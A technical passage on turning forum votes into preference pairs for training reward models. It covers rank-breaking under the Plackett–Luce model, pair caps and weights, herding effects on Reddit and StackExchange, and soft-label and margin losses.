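The *Plackett–Luce model* gives the probability of a whole ranking, and so helps to show which pairs a builder can safely take from one. It fills the places from the top. Each answer takes first place with a probability proportional to exp(r), one of the remaining answers takes second place by the same rule, and so on. For the running example, with p = exp(r):

P(W, Y, X, Z) = p_W / (p_W + p_Y + p_X + p_Z) × p_Y / (p_Y + p_X + p_Z) × p_X / (p_X + p_Z)

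With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Adding more answers does not change the probability that A ranks anywhere above B, which is σ(r_A − r_B).

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe an equivalent process in which each answer has a random waiting time, exponentially distributed with mean exp(−r), and answers are ranked by order of arrival. Under the Poisson model of voting with equal exposure, the wait for an answer's first upvote behaves this way, so the order of first upvotes follows the Plackett–Luce model exactly. The order of final totals doesn't follow it, for the same reason that majority labels exaggerate small leads. The results below are therefore a guide to the bias that picking pairs adds to the biases already in the votes.

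*Rank-breaking* means splitting a ranking into pairs and fitting them as if they were independent. An estimate is *consistent* if it settles on the true quality values as the number of rankings grows. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which sets of pairs from complete rankings give consistent estimates under the Plackett–Luce model:

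- All pairs do.
- So do all pairs that include at least one of the top k answers, and all pairs among the bottom k.
- So does the answer in place k paired with every answer below it.
- Pairs of neighbours in the ranking do not, unless all the answers are equally good.

Their test is simple to state. Among the pairs that the builder keeps, the odds that A beats B must still equal p_A / p_B. Take three answers with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and suppose readers rank them over and over:

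| Pair | Correct odds | All pairs | Top answer against each other answer | Neighbours only | First against last only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| A over C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 | 8 |

Keeping only neighbouring pairs drops the comparison between A and C whenever B ranks between them. This removes eight of A's wins over C for every one of C's wins over A, so the remaining pairs understate A's odds over C. Keeping only the first-against-last pair has the opposite effect. It keeps only the A and C comparisons that the neighbour rule drops, which doubles A's odds over C.

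When a ranking is complete, dependence between its pairs reduces precision but doesn't by itself cause bias. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this for a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, with the weights shared across questions. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs leads to the right weights, but fitting the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce formula gives a smaller error in large samples. This setting is closer to a reward model than the 2013 one, since a forum ranks each set of answers only once.

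The loss of precision may be small. In simulations with ten options and up to 1,000 rankings, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that using all pairs gave about the same squared error as fitting the full model, while using neighbours did worse. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) also describes a trade-off between precision and computing time among several consistent methods.

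### When part of the ranking is missing

Khetan and Oh studied partial rankings, in which some answers have no order between them. Using every available pair from such a ranking can give the wrong quality values, no matter how much data there is. The safe rule is to compare an answer with either all the answers ranked below it, at equal weight, or none of them.

Ties create partial rankings. If four answers score 10, 4, 4 and 1, five pairs have a winner, but the rule allows only the three that the top answer wins. It excludes both wins of a 4 over the 1, because nobody knows which of the two 4s ranks higher. (Khetan and Oh assume that the pattern of missing comparisons is fixed in advance. Ties depend on the votes, so even this repair is approximate.)

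Filtering pairs by score gap is a deliberate exception to the rule. In the running example, a minimum score ratio of 2 keeps W over X and W over Z but drops W over Y, the closest of W's three wins. The resulting gaps are too large, much like those in the last column of the table. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) generalizes the choice of pairs by giving each pair of places in the ranking its own weight. Giving close pairs less weight therefore causes a milder form of the same problem as dropping them.

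A minimum score for answers can make the gaps between them look smaller. If only the top two of the three answers in the table get into the dataset, A's odds over C fall from 4 to 2, because C gets in only when it has done unusually well. SHP's minimum score of 2 could have this effect. Under the Plackett–Luce model, dropping the *best* answers instead would not distort the odds among the rest.

The timestamp filter fails the test completely, since a given pair of answers can enter the dataset with only one result.

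A builder can safely choose pairs by any rule that ignores the vote counts, such as drawing them at random or pairing each answer with the next one posted. With the second rule, the earlier answer has still had more exposure. Pairing neighbours in rank is not safe, because the choice then depends on the votes. The safety of these rules also depends on the ranking model. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) notes that consistent rank-breaking does not extend to random utility models in general, the wider family that includes Plackett–Luce.

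### Limits that builders use

Stanford limited SHP to 50 answers per question because a few questions attract so many comments that they would otherwise dominate the data. Fifty answers can still form 1,225 pairs, though SHP's other rules usually leave far fewer. Stanford used the five-pair limit in its cooking experiment, and also advises training for fewer epochs (passes through the data) to reduce overfitting to repeated answers.

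StackExchange Paired has a tighter limit. According to Hugging Face, its builders sampled at most ten pairs per question, each with one answer rated higher than the other. *StackLlama*, a guide to training a model on StackExchange data, explains that some questions have dozens of answers and the builders wanted to limit the number of data points from each. Five answers make ten pairs, so the cap affects only questions with six or more.

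Askell and colleagues set the strictest limit, sampling one pair from each StackExchange question and one from each Reddit post. No answer then appears in two pairs, which removes the dependence described above. This discards most of the votes on questions with many answers, but the loss matters little in a dataset of 5.8 million questions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that paid raters each ranked four to nine replies to a prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs. The researchers called these pairs "very correlated". When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each of the K replies to a prompt could be used in K−1 separate updates.

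To solve this, they put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and divided the loss by the number of pairs. The model then computes r once for each reply and makes one combined update. For 50 replies, this takes 50 computations instead of the 2,450 needed to process each pair separately. The researchers report much better accuracy and loss on held-out data.

Rosset and colleagues took a similar approach with StackExchange votes, sampling questions uniformly so that those with many answers wouldn't dominate. They put all of a question's pairs in the same batch and stopped training after 16,000 steps, just short of one epoch, to avoid overfitting.

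Shuffling creates a second risk when a builder sets aside test data. If pairs from one question end up in both the training and test sets, the model is tested on answers it saw in training. Stanford avoided this by splitting SHP by question, and anyone making a new split of StackExchange Paired should do the same.

### A cap or a weight

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions with two answers each and one question with 50 answers. If every pair is used, that one question supplies 1,225 of the 2,225 pairs, or 55% of the training signal. A cap of ten pairs per question reduces its share to 1%, and weighting all questions equally reduces it to 0.1%.

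Besides affecting noise, the choice of pairs can change the best-fitting quality values. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this happens when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose readers prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. Fitting only the first two pairs puts A's quality about 2 above C's, while fitting only the third puts it about 1 above. More data on the same pairs won't remove this difference.

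The code-sample calculation gives a rough idea of how much a question deserves to count. The table shows each question's influence relative to a question with two answers, and the last column repeats that calculation with the answers split as evenly as possible:

| Answers | Every pair | Cap of ten pairs | Equal weight per question | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
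| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 10 | 1 | 37 |

The information in a question grows roughly with its number of answers, not its number of pairs. Using every pair therefore gives the largest questions far too much influence, while weighting all questions equally gives them too little. A cap of ten pairs gives too much weight to a question with five answers and too little to one with 50. Dividing each pair's loss by half the number of answers gives questions with 2, 5, 10 and 50 answers total weights of 1, 4, 9 and 49, which follow the last column fairly closely.

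There is still a good case for equal weights. The last column assumes that voters have the same tastes on every question, but one question may draw an audience that loves code samples and another an audience that doesn't. Fifty answers to the first question reveal little about what the second audience prefers. A question with many answers also repeats its own exposure pattern in hundreds of labels. Equal weights are probably better for a reward model meant to handle many kinds of question, while a builder working with a single, fairly uniform forum can let larger questions count for more.

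Weighting the pairs makes better use of the votes than capping their number. Ten random pairs from a 50-answer question include only about 17 of the answers, and a different draw would give different labels. A cap is more practical, however, because it works with ordinary software that takes a shuffled list of pairs. Weighting a shuffled list makes each update smaller, but the model still trains on the same answer up to 49 times, so weights work best with grouped batches. If a cap is used, the pairs have to be drawn at random, because keeping the ten with the largest score ratios would be another filter on the outcome.

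Little experimental evidence supports this. OpenAI's 2022 test had one rater ranking at most nine replies, and it seems to have changed the grouping and the weighting together. For votes, a builder can store every pair with its question's identifier, then compare randomly capping the pairs per question with grouped, weighted training, using the same questions for one epoch.

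## Treating many voters as one rater

Each pairwise label treats the crowd as a single rater who read two answers and chose one, but forum voters vote on answers one at a time.

### Approval and preference

This is close to *approval voting*, in which people may support as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most support wins. Its result can differ from a head-to-head vote by the same people. Suppose 100 readers see both of these answers:

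| Readers | Upvote | Prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | A and B | B |
| 45 | A only | A |

A leads by 100 votes to 55, so the dataset records A as the preferred answer. If the same readers had to choose between the two, B would win by 55 to 45. Treating the votes as Bradley–Terry comparisons gives A a quality lead of 0.60, while the head-to-head choices give B a lead of 0.20. The results differ because the 55 readers who upvoted both answers had no way to show which one they liked more, not because of exposure, posting time or luck.

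A reader who upvotes both answers doesn't change the difference between their totals, so the winner depends only on readers who upvoted exactly one. B would lead only if at least 46 of the 55 had not upvoted A. On a forum where people upvote anything useful, the labels favour answers that few readers find lacking. Where people upvote only the answer they think is best, the labels are closer to a count of first choices.

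A developer may want broad approval for a chatbot with a varied audience, but the reward model's σ(r_A − r_B) is then no longer the probability that a reader would choose A over B.

### Mixed tastes

Suppose every reader follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but readers assign different quality values. Half of them place A three units above B and B three units above C. The other half give all three the same value.

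| Comparison | Fans | Others | Whole crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| B over C | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| A over C | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

A single Bradley–Terry judge who matched the first two results would choose A over C 88% of the time, not 75%. No set of three quality values fits the last column, so the crowd violates the single-scale assumption even though each voter satisfies it. Mixtures of Bradley–Terry voters generally violate this assumption, with exceptions such as when only two answers exist.

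The problem doesn't show up in vote totals because, under the Poisson model, the votes from each group add up to another Poisson count. Every answer therefore has one expected total, and the Bradley–Terry formula still holds for the next vote. The totals fit a single scale whatever the mix of readers, but that scale measures approval and depends on how readily each group votes.

For example, let 1,000 fans upvote A, B and C at rates of 40%, 2% and 0.1%, which matches their preferences above. The 1,000 other readers upvote all three answers at the same rate:

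| Others' upvote rate | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 120 | 101 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 800 | 420 | 401 | 0.64 |

The indifferent readers vote more often in the second row than in the first, and the gap falls by more than half even though nobody's preferences change.

### Borda counts and vote totals

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model would learn if varied raters did compare the answers in pairs. Their result applies to any *hidden context*, meaning information that affects a judgement but isn't in the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

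They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks the answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others. If we ignore a small penalty on large values, minimizing the loss gives each answer a quality value at which its predicted wins, summed over all opponents, equal its actual wins. Its rank therefore depends on its overall record, not on any one opponent. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each answer any value.

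A Borda count can also overrule a majority. Add an answer C that nobody upvotes, and suppose the 55 readers from the first example rank the answers B, A, C. The other 45 put A first, but could order B and C either way:

| Ranking by the 45 | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C | Upvotes for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 72.5% | 55% | 22.5% | 100, 55, 0 |
| A, B, C | 72.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 100, 55, 0 |

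In both rows, 55 of the 100 readers prefer B to A. A reward model trained on their comparisons would put A first in one row and B first in the other, depending on where the minority ranks C. The upvotes are the same in both rows, so no one could work out the Borda order from them.

Vote-derived labels compare totals, not individual readers' choices, and with enough votes the answer with the higher expected total almost always wins. The theorem still applies to these labels, but an answer's average win rate now reflects only its place in the order of totals. Counting upvotes alone, that order follows

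expected votes on A = sum over groups of (readers in the group who saw A) × (share of them who upvote it)

The reward model therefore learns approval weighted by exposure. A group has more influence if its members read more of the page or vote more readily.

Neither kind of label measures how much a reader benefits. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Most of these customers prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though a minority needs it badly. The researchers also proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone.

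Votes can do a little better here if people who care more are also more likely to vote. Suppose 200 of 1,000 readers need the grant. An answer about it gets upvotes from 80% of them and 5% of the other 800, for a total of 200. Another answer gets upvotes from 10% of the 200 and 20% of the 800, for a total of 180. The grant answer wins, even though most readers prefer the other one. The same mechanism would help an angry minority, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

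Their remedy is a model that outputs a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some labels judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in value when they trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% on both together. A builder could try this on vote data, but exposure and posting time also affect votes and are hidden from the model, so a low percentage wouldn't show that voters had different tastes.

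### Changing the loss

Training can produce results other than Borda count. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats the choice of loss as the choice of a voting rule. The usual logistic loss follows the majority when there is only one pair to fit, but behaves like Borda count when one set of quality values has to fit many pairs at once.

They propose two alternatives. The first approximates Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons:

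Soft Kemeny loss = σ(−(r_winner − r_loser) / τ)

This loss is close to 0 when the model puts the winner well ahead and close to 1 when it puts the loser well ahead. As τ gets smaller, the total loss approaches a count of contradicted labels. The logistic loss, by contrast, keeps growing as the model puts the loser further ahead, so it depends on the size of the errors as well as their number.

The second, Soft Copeland, aims to follow Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by any majority. Its reward for putting the winner ahead levels off quickly as the gap grows, and a small penalty on large gaps keeps the values finite.

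An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven or nine options, with one adjustable number per option and no text. They mixed raters with different tastes. When one option beat every other head to head, Soft Kemeny always ranked it first, but the logistic loss often did not. The case for Soft Copeland is weaker. As it levels off more sharply, its main term also turns into a count of contradicted labels, which is Kemeny's rule. The proof that it counts wins is about wins implied by the model's own ranking, not majorities in the data.

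Changing the loss cannot recover head-to-head preferences that were lost when votes were converted to labels. In the first example, the only label is A over B, and all of these losses put A first. Labels from one list of scores never form a cycle, so if a builder uses every pair from a question, the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all return the order of the scores. The loss can still matter when labels conflict across questions, for instance if answers with worked examples win on some questions and lose on others.

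### Different people vote on each answer

So far both answers have had the same readers. If they don't, A can win even when every group likes B more:

| | Specialists | Casual readers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who upvote A | 4% | 16% |
| Share who upvote B | 6% | 20% |
| Readers of A | 200 | 800 |
| Readers of B | 800 | 200 |

Each answer has 1,000 readers, but A gets 136 votes and B gets 88. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Dividing votes by readers doesn't help, because both answers have the same number of readers. Counting only votes cast after both answers existed should make the two audiences more alike, though readers who scroll to the bottom of a page may still differ from those who stop at the top.

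Voting habits also change once the asker accepts an answer. On StackExchange, Burghardt and colleagues found that voters tended to favour older answers before acceptance and newer ones afterwards. Askers seemed to rely on simple cues more than voters did, perhaps because voting requires some reputation, so voters tend to have more expertise. A bonus for acceptance therefore adds the opinion of a different kind of rater, the asker.

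Voters are also a minority of readers. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* cites a rule of thumb that about 90% of social media users only view content. Stanford says that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The people whose votes produce a label are a small and unrepresentative part of those who might later use the chatbot.

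### Transfer between communities

Stanford advises people who train on SHP to test on the same subjects, because a reward model will do poorly on unrelated subreddits. Its example is a model trained on r/askculinary and tested on r/askcarguys, a forum about cars. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite. They trained separate models on StackExchange's mathematics site, on Stack Overflow and on the more than 170 remaining sites, and got similar accuracy on five outside benchmarks:

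| Training data | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Stack Overflow | 63.3 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| Remaining sites | 62.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 | 72.3 |

They conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic". Both findings can be right, because they concern different tasks. Stanford's warning is about predicting which answers the readers of another forum voted up. For a car forum, that takes some knowledge of cars and of what its readers find funny, rude or too long. The benchmarks compare chatbot replies, often a sound one with a flawed one. Data from a mathematics forum or a programming forum could train a model to detect errors, even if the two forums have little else in common.

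Similar averages don't show that the models agree, since two models that are each right on 75% of pairs could disagree on as many as half of them. The StackExchange sites also share software, voting rules and strict moderation, while subreddits set many of their own rules. Wang and colleagues describe consistent preferences among users "within the same forum community", which is a narrower claim than "domain-agnostic".

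The evidence for Stanford's warning is also limited. Stanford publishes no accuracy figure with the warning, and r/askcarguys has only 117 test pairs, so any accuracy measured there has a standard error of about four percentage points. A direct comparison would involve training one model per site and testing each on every other site's votes and on the benchmarks.

Until someone runs that comparison, developers building a general reward model have little reason to balance StackExchange's subjects carefully, but those who want to predict what a particular subreddit's users like should train on data from that subreddit.

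### Labels for a particular community

Another option is to include in the reward model's input which group cast the votes. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for this purpose called ComPRed, with 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. They chose groups of forums that discuss similar topics but differ in values or norms, such as r/AskHistorians, which expects detailed answers with sources, and r/History, which doesn't. They applied the timestamp filter, required a score ratio of at least 2, and kept at most five pairs per question. They also dropped pairs in which one answer had more than five times as many sentences as the other.

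They then trained two reward models on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta. One saw the subreddit's name before the question and the other didn't. The figures are accuracy on held-out pairs:

| Subject | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 |

The name helped in every group, but by at most 1.2 points. Gender and politics had some of the larger gains, which fits the idea that communities disagree most about values. The history gain is less certain because that test set came from only 591 questions.

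The small effect doesn't prove that communities mostly agree, because a question's wording often reveals which community it comes from. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the community's name is redundant where adding it brought no improvement. The dataset also lacks a planned set of identical answers that two communities voted on, which would be the clearest test of whether their tastes differ.

The subreddit's name made a clearer difference for chatbots trained on the same data with DPO. Human annotators preferred the replies of chatbots trained with the name, and those replies also scored better on automated measures. Giving a chatbot the wrong subreddit's name made its replies worse.

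Keeping the subreddit name in the data takes no extra work and lets a developer decide later whether to use it. But it doesn't make a subreddit into one rater, because each forum still has its own mixture of readers. A model can also learn from the name how busy a forum is, and traffic inflates the gaps learned from hard labels. A developer who trains with names must also decide which subreddit name to supply to the finished chatbot.

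### Votes that follow earlier votes

Readers who copy one another aren't independent judges, even if their tastes are identical. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this on an unnamed news site. According to MIT News, the site worked much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments an artificial positive or negative rating and left others alone.

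After a positive rating, the next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. A negative rating attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who wanted to correct it, and the two effects cancelled out. Positive herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or stories filed under "fun".

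The site ordered comments by age, not score, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, so the extra vote couldn't have worked by moving a comment up the page. Taylor (2013), summarizing the study in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the treatments drew in a different type of voter. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

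If a 25% increase from a single vote applied to only one of two answers, it would add log 1.25, or about 0.22, to the apparent quality gap. That's slightly more than the gap for a 55% preference.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, by Glenski and Weninger, describes a similar experiment on Reddit itself. From September 2013 to January 2014, one program picked the newest post every two minutes, and another picked the newest comment on a post that was gaining attention. The programs randomly gave each item an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the programs recorded the scores, and the researchers removed their own votes from the scores before comparing them.

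| | After an upvote | After a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Final score of posts | 11.02% higher | 5.15% lower |
| Final score of comments | No significant rise in the average | 37.4% lower |

The comment results matter more for preference labels, because answers on Reddit are comments. They reverse the 2013 results, in which upvotes had a lasting effect and downvotes didn't. Reddit's page layout may explain this. By default it shows only the top 200 comments, so a single early downvote in a long discussion could push a comment out of sight. The 37.4% would then come partly from lost exposure rather than changed opinions. The researchers didn't record each comment's position, so they couldn't separate the two.

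The comment groups also differ too much in size. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, but 35,704 comments got an upvote, 31,830 a downvote and 28,952 neither. Chance would rarely produce differences of more than several hundred. Either the program didn't assign the treatments evenly or some comments went missing, and if the missing ones were unusual, the 37.4% is unreliable. The three post groups are almost equal in size, so the smaller effects on posts are better evidence.

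Dev and colleagues point out that an answer's displayed vote total and its place on the page change together. This makes it hard to be sure of Burghardt and colleagues' conclusion that the bandwagon effect on StackExchange was "not very significant". Liu and colleagues estimate herding separately for each community, from the odds that a voter agrees with the majority so far. Their estimates could help a builder decide which sites need the most caution.

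Herding may sometimes help readers find good answers. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compared people who voted on explanations in sequence with people who voted independently. In an art course, the sequential votes were significantly more unequal, and a computer science course showed a similar trend. The researchers hypothesized that herding helped people identify good explanations more efficiently. If so, it could improve the order of the answers while exaggerating the gaps between their vote counts.

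Stanford acknowledges that SHP's labels aren't necessarily what readers would have produced by voting independently. A model trained on them may not generalize to settings where people vote without seeing the score.

### When each vote follows the current shares

Herding can distort the scores of two equally good answers. In an extreme case, answers A and B start with one vote each, and every later vote goes to A with a probability equal to A's current share of the votes. An answer that leads by 2 to 1 therefore has a two-in-three chance of getting the next vote. This model is called a Pólya urn.

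After n further votes, every possible split is equally likely. Any particular sequence that gives a votes to A and b to B has probability a! · b! / (n + 1)!, and there are n! / (a! · b!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever a and b are. A's final share is therefore as likely to be near 90% as near 50%. One answer ends with at least twice as many votes as the other when A's share is below a third or above two thirds, which happens about two times in three:

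| Total votes | Ratio of at least 2, independent votes | Ratio of at least 2, urn |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 69% | 80% |
| 60 | 1% | 68% |
| 600 | Practically never | 67% |

In the urn model, votes beyond the first few dozen hardly matter. The z measure also fails, because a lead for A of at least 300 to 200 happens 40% of the time, whereas independent votes would produce one about five times in a million.

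When each vote depends on earlier ones, a better option pulls ahead slowly. Suppose A is 10% more attractive than B, so that its odds of getting the next vote are 1.1 times the current ratio of A's votes to B's. After about 1,000 votes, A is ahead roughly 65% of the time. If the votes were independent, it would be ahead about 93% of the time.

Real voters don't follow the current shares as closely as draws from the urn do. In the urn, one extra vote for A at the start raises its expected final share from a half to two thirds, an increase of 33%. The increases in final score were 25% in the 2013 experiment and 11% for Reddit posts. Score and share aren't quite the same quantity, but the increases in score are large enough that a minimum ratio or z chosen for independent votes will probably let through many more lucky winners than calculated.

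## Turning a pair into a training target

After choosing the pairs, a builder has to turn each pair's two scores into something a reward model can learn from. Most projects record only the winner, but the same scores can also supply a probability, a minimum gap, a separate label for each answer or a pair of ratings.

These three pairs have the same vote ratio but very different numbers of votes:

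| Upvotes | Hard label | Soft label | Best gap for the soft label | Hinge margin | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 30 and 20 | 1 | 0.596 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 300 and 200 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

### Hard labels

Hugging Face's StackExchange example trains on 100,000 pairs and holds out 50,000 for testing. It uses the standard loss, −log σ(r_A − r_B), where A is the answer with the higher score. All three pairs in the table would get the same label and loss.

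Because the label records only which answer had the majority, the fitted gap also grows with traffic, even when readers' preferences stay the same.

### Soft labels from vote shares

A soft label replaces the winner with a probability q that A is preferred:

loss = −q · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

With q = 1, this is the standard loss. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = q, so each pair has a finite best gap between r_A and r_B, and training shrinks the gap if it grows past that value.

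Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, calculate q from the votes. If A has a votes and B has b,

q = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is the same as giving each answer c extra votes. Cho and colleagues derive it by assuming that, before anyone votes, A's true share follows a Beta distribution centred on one half. They treat the votes as independent coin tosses, update the distribution, and use its mean as q. The best gap is then log((a + c) / (b + c)). The table above uses c = 1, which makes every share equally likely before anyone votes.

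They tested the method on SHP, using Reddit scores as vote counts. Those scores already include each author's automatic vote, so if nobody downvotes, dividing A's score by the sum of the two scores gives the smoothed share with c = 1. Adding another vote to each side, as Cho and colleagues do, gives c = 2 on readers' votes. The difference matters only for answers with few votes. Hidden downvotes are a bigger problem because the formula treats the scores as counts of coin tosses, but a net score is upvotes minus downvotes.

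Soft labels also give the running example a finite best fit, which its six hard labels did not have. If each label is an answer's share of the pair's combined score, the best-fitting gaps in quality are 0.29 for W over Y, 0.41 for Y over X and 0.69 for W over X. Before rounding, the first two add up to the third, and the quality values log 120, log 90, log 60 and log 8 fit all six labels exactly.

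A soft label is only as reliable as the votes used to compute it. W over Z gets a label of 0.94 even though Z arrived late, and herding can shift a vote share just as it can change a winner. When q comes from forum votes, it estimates A's share of the approval, rather than the share of people who prefer A, which is what it estimates when annotators compare the two replies directly.

### Does the vote share help?

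Cho and colleagues trained two 2023 language models on SHP with versions of DPO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each chatbot's replies to 805 prompts with those of the same model before preference training. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained chatbot won, with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

| Target | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 55.9 | 32.7 |
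| 0.9 for every pair | 51.6 | 35.0 |
| 0.7 for every pair | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Smoothed vote share | 57.1 | 55.4 |

On LLaMA, hard labels made the chatbot much worse than it was before. Vote shares produced a 23-point gain, but labeling every pair 0.7 recovered 19 of those points without using any votes. On Pythia, the same constant label hurt, while vote shares did about as well as hard labels. The strongest argument for vote shares is that they worked reasonably well on both models.

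*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) puts DPO with a constant soft label in the same class as ordinary DPO, meaning that the two have the same ideal ordering of replies. The LLaMA results show that they can still end up far apart in practice. The gap kept growing throughout training with hard labels but levelled off with vote shares.

Soft labels also put more emphasis on pairs with a large vote gap. In SHP, the winners of those pairs were about 15% longer than the winners of close pairs, and the models trained on vote shares wrote longer replies. If large gaps partly reflect exposure, soft labels emphasise exposure too.

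### Why soft labels still need weights

The soft loss counts every pair once, however many people voted. When the model starts with equal quality values, the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude q − 0.5, which is 0.071 for 3 votes against 2 and 0.100 for 300 against 200. The second pair has 100 times as many votes, but its gradient is only 1.4 times as large.

Suppose that in each of two pairs, only one answer includes a worked example. That answer loses the first pair by 2 votes to 3 and wins the second by 300 to 200. If the pairs have equal weight, the single score gap that best fits both is 0.06, so the model learns almost no preference for worked examples. Weighting each pair by its number of votes raises the gap to 0.40.

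The Poisson model leads to the same weight. Given the total number of votes, and leaving out a constant, its loss for a pair is

−a · log σ(r_A − r_B) − b · log σ(r_B − r_A)

This is the soft loss with c = 0, multiplied by a + b. Smoothing then matters less and can do harm. For example, over many pairs with five votes each and a true share of 60%, the unsmoothed shares average 60%, which gives the correct gap of 0.41. With c = 1, the labels average 57.1% and the fitted gap is 0.29.

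If voters influence one another, though, 500 votes are worth fewer than 500 independent comparisons. A standard correction for correlated votes replaces n votes with

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.05, then 5, 50 and 500 votes count as about 4, 14 and 19. In the extreme case of the Pólya urn, ρ is one third, so no number of votes is worth more than three independent ones. A builder who can't estimate ρ can get much the same effect by capping the weight at about 20, which also stops a few busy questions from dominating the training.

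The weight should be based on the total number of votes, not on the lead, because weighting by the lead exaggerates gaps, as a score threshold does. A builder who uses soft labels should also keep the close pairs, because the model learns from them where readers barely have a preference.

### Margins from vote ratios

Rosset and colleagues use a *hinge loss*, which is zero once the winner is far enough ahead:

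loss = max(0, m − (r_A − r_B)), with m = log₁₀(votes for A / votes for B)

The margin m is 0.18 for a vote ratio of 1.5, 0.30 for a ratio of 2, and 1 for a ratio of 10. They report that this margin worked best. Machine-written answers have no votes, so pairs of them get a fixed margin of 0.25, equivalent to a vote ratio of about 1.8. The formula needs a positive count for both answers, so a builder also has to decide how to handle counts of zero.

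With equal exposure, the margin is proportional to the quality gap. A base-10 logarithm is 0.43 times the natural logarithm, so every margin is 43% of the gap the votes imply, which does little harm because the factor is the same for all pairs.

The drawback is that when labels conflict, how often a feature wins has no effect on the size of the learned gap. If every pair has a vote ratio of 1.5, the total hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 0.18 whether worked examples win 55% or 95% of the time. The majority of the labels determines the direction of the gap, and the margin determines its size. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the win rate but not the vote ratio, while a weighted soft label uses both.

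### Strengths that annotators state

Two other losses add the strength of a preference, m, to the Bradley–Terry loss:

margin loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(r_A − r_B)

The first requires a larger gap for a stronger preference. The second gives the pair more weight, as if it appeared m times in the dataset. Under both, no finite gap is optimal for a single pair.

At Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared these losses on about 7,000 pairs of chatbot replies. For most pairs, at least three annotators read both replies and said whether one was slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). The reward models used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench:

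| Loss | Trained from the chatbot | Trained first to predict helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss was about one point ahead both times, a small but consistent lead on a test of 2,985 tasks.

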